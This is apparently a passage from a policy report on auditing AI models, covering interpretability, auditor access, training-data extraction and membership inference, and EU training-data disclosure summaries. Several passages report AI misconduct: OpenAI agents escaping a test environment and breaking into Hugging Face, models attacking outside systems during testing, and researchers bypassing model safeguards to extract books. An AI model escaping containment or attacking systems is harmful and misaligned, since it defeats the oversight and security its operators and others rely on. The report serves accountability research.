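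### What interpretability researchers now expect

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour. If researchers understood a model completely, they could tell a regulator what it would do in untested situations. The leading groups no longer treat this as their immediate goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving particular safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, including monitoring activations and investigating why models have misbehaved.

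Researchers had hoped to use earlier tools, like the sparse autoencoder, to list every concept in a model, but the results were disappointing. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams studying the same model got different lists, and a component that seemed to stand for God might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, these tools generally did no better than simpler methods.

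Lindsey's other reason is that examining models' internals has become more urgent. Auditors have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write down as they work, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AI Security Institute report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, calls white-box methods a "promising backstop" but concludes that they are not yet mature enough to replace what auditors are losing. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced methods remain experimental.

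Some researchers are more optimistic. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire wrote that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. In a preliminary study of a model with 32 billion weights, he estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles", which seem to be a neuron's positive and negative sides counted separately, had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), calls the result important but says it doesn't mean that interpretability will soon be solved. Even a regulator who knew what each neuron responds to would still be far from knowing what billions of weights will do together.

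Anthropic has taken a different approach and trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. Sheshadri and colleagues included a related tool in their audits, a model that answers questions about another model's activations. It was one of their two best white-box tools, and with it the agent discovered the scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 attempts. An inspector can easily read such translations, but would have to confirm them in some other way because a language model produces them and they may be wrong.

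Knowledge of a drug's mechanism can replace some of the evidence regulators would otherwise demand from trials. Interpretability can't yet do this for AI models. It can help people decide where to look, as the autoencoder did, and help explain an incident afterward. No method described here could justify releasing a model that has failed a capability test or hasn't been given one.

### How much access is enough

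The experiments support giving regulators different kinds of access for different rules. Checking for unequal treatment requires many queries, looking for a hidden ability requires permission to train the model, and detecting a familiar kind of lie requires the activations of perhaps one layer. None of the experiments shows that a regulator always needs a copy of the weights.

The evidence is still too thin to write these distinctions into law with much confidence. Marks and colleagues had four teams, and Taylor and Black's main game had five models and one blue team. If one level of access let auditors find 60 per cent of planted problems and another 80 per cent, researchers would need about 80 audits at each level to have a good chance of detecting the difference. AuditBench has enough audits but relies on a fairly weak auditor.

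A convincing study would randomly assign skilled teams to four levels of access: ordinary conversation, control over the prompt format with access to word probabilities, the right to train the model on the developer's computers, and full white-box access. All teams would get the same time and computing power. The models should include honest ones with odd habits, so that false alarms lower a team's score. Some should have faults that arose by accident in ordinary training, because Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which would make white-box tools look better than they are. If the teams that could train the model did as well as those with full access, a law could let developers keep their weights private but require them to run an auditor's training experiments.

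Real investigations have had less access than most of these teams would have. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even the black-box access that Cen and Alur consider the minimum.

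## Whether a disclosure can be checked

A developer that publishes an account of its training data claims that it used the material it lists and that it used nothing else of importance. Outsiders can sometimes disprove the second claim by showing that a model has memorised a work missing from the list. They cannot prove that claim true, and even an inspector with the developer's files would struggle to. The account also has to be specific enough to disprove. If a developer describes its data only as publicly available web pages, a newspaper article that turns up in the model's answers doesn't prove the description wrong. Shen and colleagues think the facts that AB 2013 requires, such as a range for the number of data points, are too general for anyone to verify from the model alone.

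### Getting a model to repeat its training data

The most persuasive outside test is extraction, or getting a model to reproduce passages of its training data. A long exact match is very hard to explain unless the model was trained on the passage. Even if a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, it would produce a particular 50-token passage only about once in 2⁵⁰ (roughly 10¹⁵) attempts. Researchers therefore usually disregard matches shorter than 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

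Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023 with simple, repetitive prompts. They could not see OpenAI's data, so they counted only output that exactly matched at least 50 tokens of a large collection of text that developers had probably used. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked them to continue, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. In their most successful runs, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3, and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request.

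These results are not representative of books in general, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had already memorised heavily. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. A developer can't rely on safeguards to hide its use of a very famous novel, but someone who wrote an obscure one probably can't find out whether it was used by trying to extract its text.

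Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce more of its training text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of other books. The longest unbroken passages the models reproduced were more than 460 words long. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, which they must have learned in earlier training.

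The headline figure from this work, up to 85–90 per cent of a book, is much weaker evidence. It counts every match of five or more words across 100 attempts at each excerpt. Cooper (2026) objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that phrases like "two cups on the table" would qualify, and that a detailed summary can give away the wording. The researchers' own breakdown supports this objection. For authors outside the fine-tuning data, matches covered about 49 per cent of a book on average, but only 5.6 per cent of that coverage, or under 3 per cent of the text, came from runs of 50 words or more. The share was far higher for some books, and GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of that length. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction.

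Long passages can also suggest where a developer got its text. The fine-tuning researchers searched two collections of web pages totalling more than 8 trillion tokens and found no exact copy of about 90 per cent of the passages over 150 words. But 80 of their 81 test books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books. This suggests that the developers trained on whole books, not just extracts posted online. It doesn't prove piracy, because a company could have bought and scanned the same books.

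### When a match is evidence

A model can also complete text that its developer has removed from the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and collected about 152,000 passages of 50 tokens whose second half it could supply word for word. They deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained the model again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

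The researchers looked up some of the surviving passages and found near-copies of every one in the original data, so the model had not reinvented distinctive prose by chance. Under the strictest filter, what remained was mostly predictable text, such as counting in Roman numerals. The experiment mainly shows how much the result depends on what counts as a match.

In a second experiment, the same team took recent texts that the models could not have seen and fine-tuned the models on up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. They replaced some tokens at random or switched letters between capitals and lower case, so that no long run of tokens matched the original. Several models then recited the original. A dishonest developer could do the same to a news article, search its training data, truthfully report no match, and still sell a model that repeats the article.

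Researchers can account for accidental matches by comparing the suspect text with similar text that cannot have been in the model's training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from before and after a model's training cut-off. Given the start of a passage, the model produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5 per cent of the older passages and about 1.8 per cent of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, so predictability explained almost none of the apparent memorisation.

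Cooper and colleagues also show how much extraction misses. Llama 3.1's training data included both *The Da Vinci Code* and the thriller *Killer Instinct*. Using newer novels by the same writers as a baseline, they found that the largest Llama model they tested had memorised 68.5 per cent of the first book and practically none of the second. Even for *The Da Vinci Code*, a tester making 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to see only 12.3 per cent of the book. A failed extraction is therefore no evidence that a developer left a book out of the training data.

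### Membership inference

Membership inference does not need the model to recite anything. The tester measures how probable the model finds a document and asks whether that is higher than it would be if the developer had not used it. A model finds a routine press release probable whether or not it has seen it, so the better tests subtract the score of a reference model that never trained on the document:

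*s*(*d*) = *L*ₜ(*d*) − *L*ᵣ(*d*)

Here *L*ₜ is the average log-probability per token under the model being tested, and *L*ᵣ is the same average under the reference model. A high *s* suggests that the developer used document *d*.

One document among billions barely changes a model, so its use in training is hard to detect. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the change by repeating the last stage of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair at random. The Allen Institute's original model, trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, served as a nearly perfect reference. Training on a new document once raised the probability the model gave each of its tokens by about 2 per cent on average. But token probabilities rose by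 about 4 per cent for scientific papers that neither model had been trained on, because the retrained model had learned from other papers like them. A tester could easily mistake a model's familiarity with a subject for evidence that it was trained on a particular document.

In larger experiments, tests still cannot reliably tell whether a text was in a model's training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 methods on models with up to 32 billion weights. The best methods had an average AUROC of 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5, and results stopped improving between 13 and 32 billion weights. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used more than 4,000 reference models, far more than any author or regulator could afford to train, and its AUROC stayed below 0.7 under realistic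 conditions. According to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), the tests work much better on fine-tuning data.

Even a fairly good test produces mostly false alarms when few of the tested documents were used in training. Suppose a developer used 1 in 1,000 of the documents that people ask about, and a test catches 10 per cent of the used ones while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. Of 100,000 documents, 100 were used, and the test catches 10 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 unused ones, so only 10 of the 1,009 flagged documents, about 1 per cent, were used. The table repeats the calculation with measured catch rates, including the one that *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports for the data used to fine-tune GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

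| Test, wrongly flagging 1% of unused documents | Used documents caught | Flagged documents really used |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 1.0% |
| Banaei and colleagues, simple score | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Banaei and colleagues, improved score | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| The same, with a separate threshold for each type of source | 31.4% | 3.0% |
| Ilić and colleagues, fine-tuning data | 66.3% | 6.2% |

Even the 1 per cent false alarm rate is optimistic for a closed model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody outside the company can establish the true rate, because that would require documents known to be absent from the secret data but otherwise just like the one in question. Owners can avoid this problem by planting a canary, a random string, in a text before publishing it, though they cannot do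 this for books already in print. If an owner generates 1,000 strings, publishes one, and later finds that a model gives that one a higher probability than the other 999, the odds of this happening by luck are 1 in 1,000.

Whole collections are easier to detect, because small effects add up. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a developer had used a collection, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A tester would need 87 pairs with a more realistic reference model, the published copy of the model from before the last stage of training. A newspaper has enough articles, provided it can find comparable ones that the developer did not use. It would also need the model's word probabilities and a suitable reference model. A regulator could order a developer to supply both without asking for any of the training data.

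### What lawsuits have uncovered

Some facts about training data leave no trace in a model. Ahmed and colleagues note that the writers who sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the case behind the searchable list of books, did not demonstrate substantial extraction from Claude. They learned what had happened from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. In his June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and had later bought and scanned millions of printed ones.

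Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. No test of Claude could have shown whether Anthropic's copies were pirated, because a novel contains the same words whether a company buys it or steals it. Anthropic had also kept pirated files after deciding not to train on them, and testing a model cannot reveal files it was never trained on.

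In 2024, during the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, the company let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. The lawyers told the court that November that they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased some of their results. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, so the lawyers could not use it to trace where the newspaper's articles had been used. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, and OpenAI disputed their account. The episode shows that inspectors need to control their own records, even when a company cooperates.

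Inspectors also need to know how to search. Shen and colleagues warn that someone without technical training might search only for exact phrases and miss the garbled articles described above.

Lawsuits are a slow and haphazard way to check a disclosure. Anthropic downloaded the pirated books in 2021 and 2022, and the public learned the full extent only in 2025. Discovery covers only what is relevant to one dispute, and only people with a legal claim and enough money can start it. But it can reveal facts that outside tests cannot, and a regulator with similar powers could demand the same purchase records and internal messages without waiting for someone to sue.

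### Proving what went into a training run

Researchers have also tried to design proofs that don't require trusting the developer. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a developer give an auditor a transcript of the training run, containing the data, the code and copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor then checks that training on this data produces these weights.

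The developer first computes a digital fingerprint of every document, a short code that changes completely if a single character is altered. Together, the fingerprints determine the random starting weights and the order of the documents. This stops a dishonest developer from working backwards from a finished model to an innocent dataset that appears to produce it, because any change to the dataset would also change the starting weights and the order.

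Next the auditor tests what the model remembered at each stage. Choi and colleagues found that a model remembers text best just after training on it. They measure this as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = *L*ᵥ(*W*) − *L*(*d*, *W*)

where *L*(*d*, *W*) is the loss on document *d* with the saved weights *W*, and *L*ᵥ(*W*) is the average loss on documents held back from training. If the transcript is honest, *M* jumps at the first copy of the weights saved after the model supposedly saw *d*. Checking 1 per cent of the documents is enough to expose invented copies. Finally, the auditor looks for unusually large changes between one saved copy and the next, repeats the training for those segments, and compares the results. They never match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences.

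This method caught several kinds of cheating in simulated frauds. When the researchers added undeclared computer code amounting to 5 per cent of one segment, the memory test missed it, because an auditor can only test for data that has been declared. But the weights changed suspiciously, and retraining the segment confirmed the problem.

The memory tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training, not counting any retraining. For GPT-4, using the outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, that would be 2.6 × 10²³, or about four-fifths of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A government could afford this for a few models a year. However, Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 124 million weights and checked the memory effect on models with up to 1 billion. The auditor would need hardware like the developer's and would see all the developer's secrets.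 The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the data is not fixed in advance.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing what went into it. In principle, a developer could publish fingerprints of its data and weights, then prove that training on the data produced the weights, while keeping both secret. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that this takes too much computation to be practical for models of the kind now in use. Their own system proves only how well a finished model with secret weights scores on given sequences of text. For a model with 13 billion weights, producing the proof took 131 seconds for the operations it covers, and checking it took under half a second. Such a proof would help an auditor confirm a reported test score, but it reveals little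 about the training data, because very different datasets can lead to the same score.

Secure hardware is a third approach. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, compute a fingerprint of the code and data they process, and sign the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor could compare the signed fingerprints with the declared dataset without reading it. This adds far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, and Nvidia already sells AI chips with such features. But a frontier model trains on many thousands of chips, and no frontier developer appears to have published a signed record of a full training run. The auditor would also have to trust the manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections on secure chips, often using physical access to the chips, which a developer with its own data centre would also have.

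### Showing that nothing else went in

All three kinds of proof are better at showing that a developer used the listed data than at showing that it used nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would hold training data, describes the simplest fraud, in which a developer trains on privately scraped data, continues on the approved data, and presents only the second stage. To rule this out, the auditor must trace the model back to its initial random weights, and checking every step would amount to repeating the training.

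An auditor who checks only some training segments can miss undeclared data. If such data affected 20 of 100 segments, an auditor who retrained ten at random would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it affected only one segment, the chance would be 10 per cent. A developer could also make undeclared data harder to detect by spreading it across all the segments. Books3 holds about 190,000 books, or 19 billion tokens if each book has 100,000. Mixed evenly into 15 trillion declared tokens, they would add 0.13 per cent to each segment, far below the 5 per cent that Choi and colleagues tested. They accept that their method therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. Secure chips can also miss undeclared training, since they record only the computation that passes through them.

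Nobody can currently certify that an account of a frontier model's training data is complete, but a regulator can still make a false account risky. It could require developers to deposit fingerprints of their data before training, so that they could not change the list afterwards. If someone later extracted a long passage from a book, inspectors could check whether the deposit covered that book. Leaving out one obscure title would still be fairly safe, but the risk would grow with each omission. If 50 unlisted books each had an independent 5 per cent chance of turning up through extraction, there would be a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. A single confirmed omission would then justify the kind of search through files and messages that exposed Anthropic's pirated library.

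## What disclosure laws have produced so far

European and American disclosure laws mostly require written descriptions. They do not make developers deposit fingerprints of their training data or let inspectors repeat part of a training run. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers that had stopped volunteering such descriptions provided them because EU law required it. A regulator can learn a few useful facts from these documents, such as when a developer stopped collecting data, but almost nothing about what a model can do. The EU's AI Office can also demand records in confidence. Those records could be far more useful, but nobody outside the Commission can yet judge whether they are.

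### The EU's public summary

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The duty also covers developers that give their models away. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published in July, contains the required form for the summary.

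The first part of the form identifies the developer and the model and gives the rough size of the training data. For text, the developer ticks one of three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The second part covers the sources, which include public datasets, private datasets, web pages the developer crawled, user data and synthetic data. In the third part, the developer explains how it honored website owners' opt-outs from AI training and how it removed illegal content. The answers must cover every stage of training, including the later stages that developers used to leave out.

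In the EU, how much developers must disclose about training data depends on its source. They must name large public datasets, but private ones only if they are already publicly known. For licensed data, they need only disclose that they have licences and whether these cover text, images or something else. To protect trade secrets, the Commission did not require developers to give each source's share of the mix. OpenAI's 2020 table for GPT-3 therefore disclosed more about the mix than the EU now requires.

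The size bands are also very wide. Maynard, who collects the summaries, points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a small open model with 3 billion weights falls into the same top band as the frontier models. GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, would be in the middle band, as would a model trained on 30 times as many.

The most revealing item on the form is the list of websites. A developer must disclose the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains. If a crawler had collected text from 5 million domains, the 10 per cent list would have 500,000 names, enough to include many local newspapers and specialist forums. The Commission recommends that developers tell owners of unlisted domains, on request, whether their site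 was used. This is close to the yes-or-no lookup an author would need to find out whether her novel was used, but it works by website rather than by book, and developers are free to refuse.

The European Commission's wording has given developers some room to avoid listing domains. In the main text of the notice, the Commission asks for the top domains "in a summarised narrative form". In a footnote, it specifies that developers must name the domains and gives "example.com" as a sample entry. On its website, it describes the requirement as a list of the top 10 per cent of domains. A developer that describes its sources in general terms can cite the main text, but the footnote and the website make that a weak defence.

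The Commission says the summary is meant to help people enforce copyright and data protection law, to let companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is, and to support research and competition. These aims don't include preventing cyberattacks or pandemics, so if the summary lacks information about dangerous abilities, that is a limit of its design and not the fault of developers.

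### What the AI Office can demand in private

Developers must also keep technical documentation that the AI Office can ask to see. Under Annex XI of the Act, this must include the model's architecture and number of weights, how it was trained, where the data came from and how it was selected, and the computing power used. OpenAI withheld most of this information from its public GPT-4 report. Models released under open licences are exempt from some of these documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

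According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models and try to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the models from cyberattack. Developers send documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission says keeps them confidential.

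Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these requirements. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and further information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and request access through the developer's API or by other technical means, including access to source code. Few other laws give a regulator any way to examine a model's internals. Article 92 does not mention weights or activations, so a developer might dispute a demand for them, but "other technical means" could plausibly cover both.

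Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. According to the legal news site Mondaq, a developer can also be fined for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation, and in serious cases the AI Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU. Since inspectors often can't verify an account of training data, the fines give companies a reason to answer truthfully.

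The AI Office will not use these powers to settle individual copyright disputes. According to the notice, the Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but will not check whether the developer used particular works. An author who suspects that a developer trained a model on her novel still has to go to court.

### From five summaries to eighty

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for ignoring it. The wording of the duty did not change, so comparing compliance before and after the Commission gained that power gives a rough measure of how much the threat of a fine matters.

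The leading developers published almost nothing during the first period. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) noted in December that OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's latest models had all come out in the EU after the duty began without a meaningful summary of their training data. The companies had at most added a few lines about the data to other documents.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for all summaries of training content published by 12 January 2026 and found five. They wrote 242 measures to grade each part of the form and the document as a whole. Some measures concern transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct), and others concern usefulness (whether readers can find, understand and act on it). Because the researchers could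 not see the training data, they could grade how well a developer answered the questions but could not verify that the answers were true.

Four of the five summaries passed. The one for Apertus, the Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, earned top grades, while Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. Blankvoort and colleagues concluded that if small teams of researchers could fill in the form properly, rich companies could too. This is a fair answer to complaints about paperwork, but it doesn't address the complaint about trade secrets, because a team that publishes all its data anyway has no secrets in that data to protect.

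The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued to count public summaries. The table combines figures from the original study, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and its current tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Count | Summaries found | Models that seem to need one but lack it |
|---|---|---|
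| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Latest | 80 | 46 |

Several leading developers published their training-content summaries just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Google dated its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family 2 July, at least seven months after the first of those models went on sale in the EU. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. The companies have been punctual with newer models. Anthropic dated its summary for Claude Opus 5 the day of the model's release, and OpenAI dated the one for GPT-6 Astra the day before release.

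Maynard suggests that some of the early missing summaries may not have been due yet, because models already on the market in August 2025 do not need one until August 2027. This explains some cases but not the models Open Future listed, which were all released after the duty began. Maynard also listed Anthropic's Fable 5, a June 2026 model, as missing a summary. The timing of the summaries suggests that the companies were waiting for enforcement.

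The lab's totals are imprecise. Developers can publish a summary anywhere on their websites, and there is no official register, so the lab has to search by hand. It found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act. Twelve of the 16 summaries it has found but not yet graded are Microsoft's, and several of those describe early Phi models, whose summaries were not due until 2027. The lab may also undercount the models that are covered. It lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing a summary, although Google says the model belongs to the Gemini 3 Pro family, which has one. The lab objects that models in a family can be trained very differently. The Commission lets several models share a summary only if the contents would be identical, so Google would have to show that they are.

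Even allowing for these errors, some gaps are hard to explain. The lab could not find a summary for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. The share of models with a summary has barely changed, from 66 per cent in August to 63 per cent in the latest count, because developers keep releasing models.

### What the leading developers disclosed

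The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Apertus 1.5. Google's size band comes from Maynard's dataset, and the grades come from the lab's tracker.

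| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro family | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None | 18, with their licences |
| Amount of text, in tokens | Over 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Websites crawled | Kinds of site | Kinds of site | Kinds of site | No details |
| User data | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Feedback, and chats that users agree to share | From Google products, including Gemini chats | None |
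| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and unnamed others | Unnamed | Gemini 3 models, and unnamed others | Unnamed |
| Latest data | 6 August 2026 | July 2026 | January 2025, with possible updates | 28 April 2026 |
| Grade for transparency | C+ | C | C+ | B+ |
| Grade for usefulness | D+ | D+ | C | A+ |

None of the three large companies named any website it had crawled. OpenAI listed categories such as legal resources and document-sharing services. Anthropic gave similar categories and added that the sites included "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net", which appear in almost any collection of web pages. A newspaper cannot learn from either answer whether the company copied its articles. Both companies named Common Crawl, a web archive, but not the editions they used. The archive's contents change between editions, so a reader who searched it could not be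 sure of searching the right pages.

The Swiss institute's summary is much better but incomplete. It names and links to its main public datasets, and the institute has published or promised the code used to prepare them. But the institute reported using crawlers and synthetic data without naming the crawlers or the models that generated the data.

Some answers are hard to compare because the companies read the same question differently. The form has separate questions about whether a developer trained on users' conversations with "the AI model" and with its other products. OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second, naming ChatGPT. Its answers make sense if "the AI model" means GPT-6 Astra itself, which had no users before its release. Anthropic answered yes to both. Someone who looked only at the first question would wrongly conclude that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, doesn't train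 on its customers' chats.

The form has a yes box and a no box for whether the developer has commercial licensing agreements with rights holders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked that, explaining that it has broad partnerships which may include access to archives. It also gave the period of its own crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was not founded until December 2015. The dates presumably include pages that someone else collected earlier. A regulator could clear up both points with a short letter, which suggests that officials can use these summaries to decide what to ask next.

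The collection dates are more directly useful, because they help testers confirm that a model wasn't trained on the exam questions. OpenAI's summary shows that the version released in September wasn't trained on any exam published after 6 August 2026. But OpenAI applies the same summary to all later releases of GPT-6 Astra, which could include newer data. The Commission requires developers that continue training a model on new data to revise its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant, so an exam could be in a model's training data for months before the public date changed. Google's answer is even less helpful, because it gave the model's "knowledge cut-off" and added that it might update models afterwards.

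OpenAI's list of the models that wrote its synthetic data could also help an investigator. If someone discovered that GPT-5.6 tended to write insecure code, officials would know to check whether GPT-6 Astra had learned to do the same from it. Anthropic disclosed only that it had used language models, vision models and speech-to-text models, some of them its own.

The summaries give a regulator almost no information about dangerous abilities. OpenAI describes its data as filtered for quality and safety, and Anthropic mentions filtering and blocking illegal content. Neither discloses whether it removed text on biological weapons, how much it removed or whether the filter worked. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these facts would be worth having. The summaries also do not describe the tasks used in reinforcement learning, beyond Anthropic's mention of prompts and preference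 data.

The lab's detailed scores, in *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, show the same weakness across the industry. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI earned more than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. The summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each scored 24 out of 100 for the usefulness of their information about crawled websites, and the one for Gemini 3 Pro scored 39. The best grades went mostly to European and open-source developers, including Pleias, OpenLLM France and Hugging Face. The lab wants fuller disclosure and its grades have no legal force, so the AI Office may accept summaries that the lab considers poor. But the Commission has specifically asked for the missing domain names, and their absence doesn't depend on anyone's grading.

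### The first formal requests

The Commission first used its new powers within a month. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The exact day it sent them is unclear, but Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong because Borak's report appeared three days earlier. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

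Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety and security, including independent evaluations, protection of the models, and monitoring after release. Its recipients included the developers of some of the most advanced models. The second requested training summaries and explanations of copyright compliance from more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Borak and Arab 48 link the figure of 30 to safety questions too, so the two groups may overlap. The Commission has not named the companies.

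If Mondaq is right, the AI Office probably did not ask OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for missing summaries, since all three had published some summaries by then. It would have started with companies that had published nothing and left vague summaries for later. This order is sensible for a small staff, but it means the first requests did not test whether ".com, .org, and .net" is a sufficient answer.

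The requests may have had some effect. On 7 August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Its latest count also includes summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, though these three might have been planning to publish anyway. The lab still lists none from Alibaba or from Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 it had singled out as a rival to the large American models. DeepSeek's grades are among the lowest, at D+ for both transparency and usefulness.

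Much less is known about the private answers. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies on safety and security, though Arab 48 stresses that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission could draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the AI Office has also gained 38 staff and a channel through which employees can report violations in confidence. A staff of that size can easily read 80 summaries of seven or eight pages each, but checking the confidential files behind them would take much longer.

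The Commission also received information before its powers began. Financial Express reports that in July, before telling the public, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about incidents in which their models had attacked outside computer systems during testing. Officials described these disclosures as voluntary. A regulator can therefore learn important facts without formal powers, at least from companies that expect to be regulated soon. But the companies decided what to report, and a regulator that relies on voluntary disclosure cannot know what they left out.

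### California's twelve items

Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the twelve items that a summary must cover under California's training data law. A developer that operates in both California and the EU has to satisfy both laws. As one way to see what California adds, the table shows how many of the twelve items OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 already cover.

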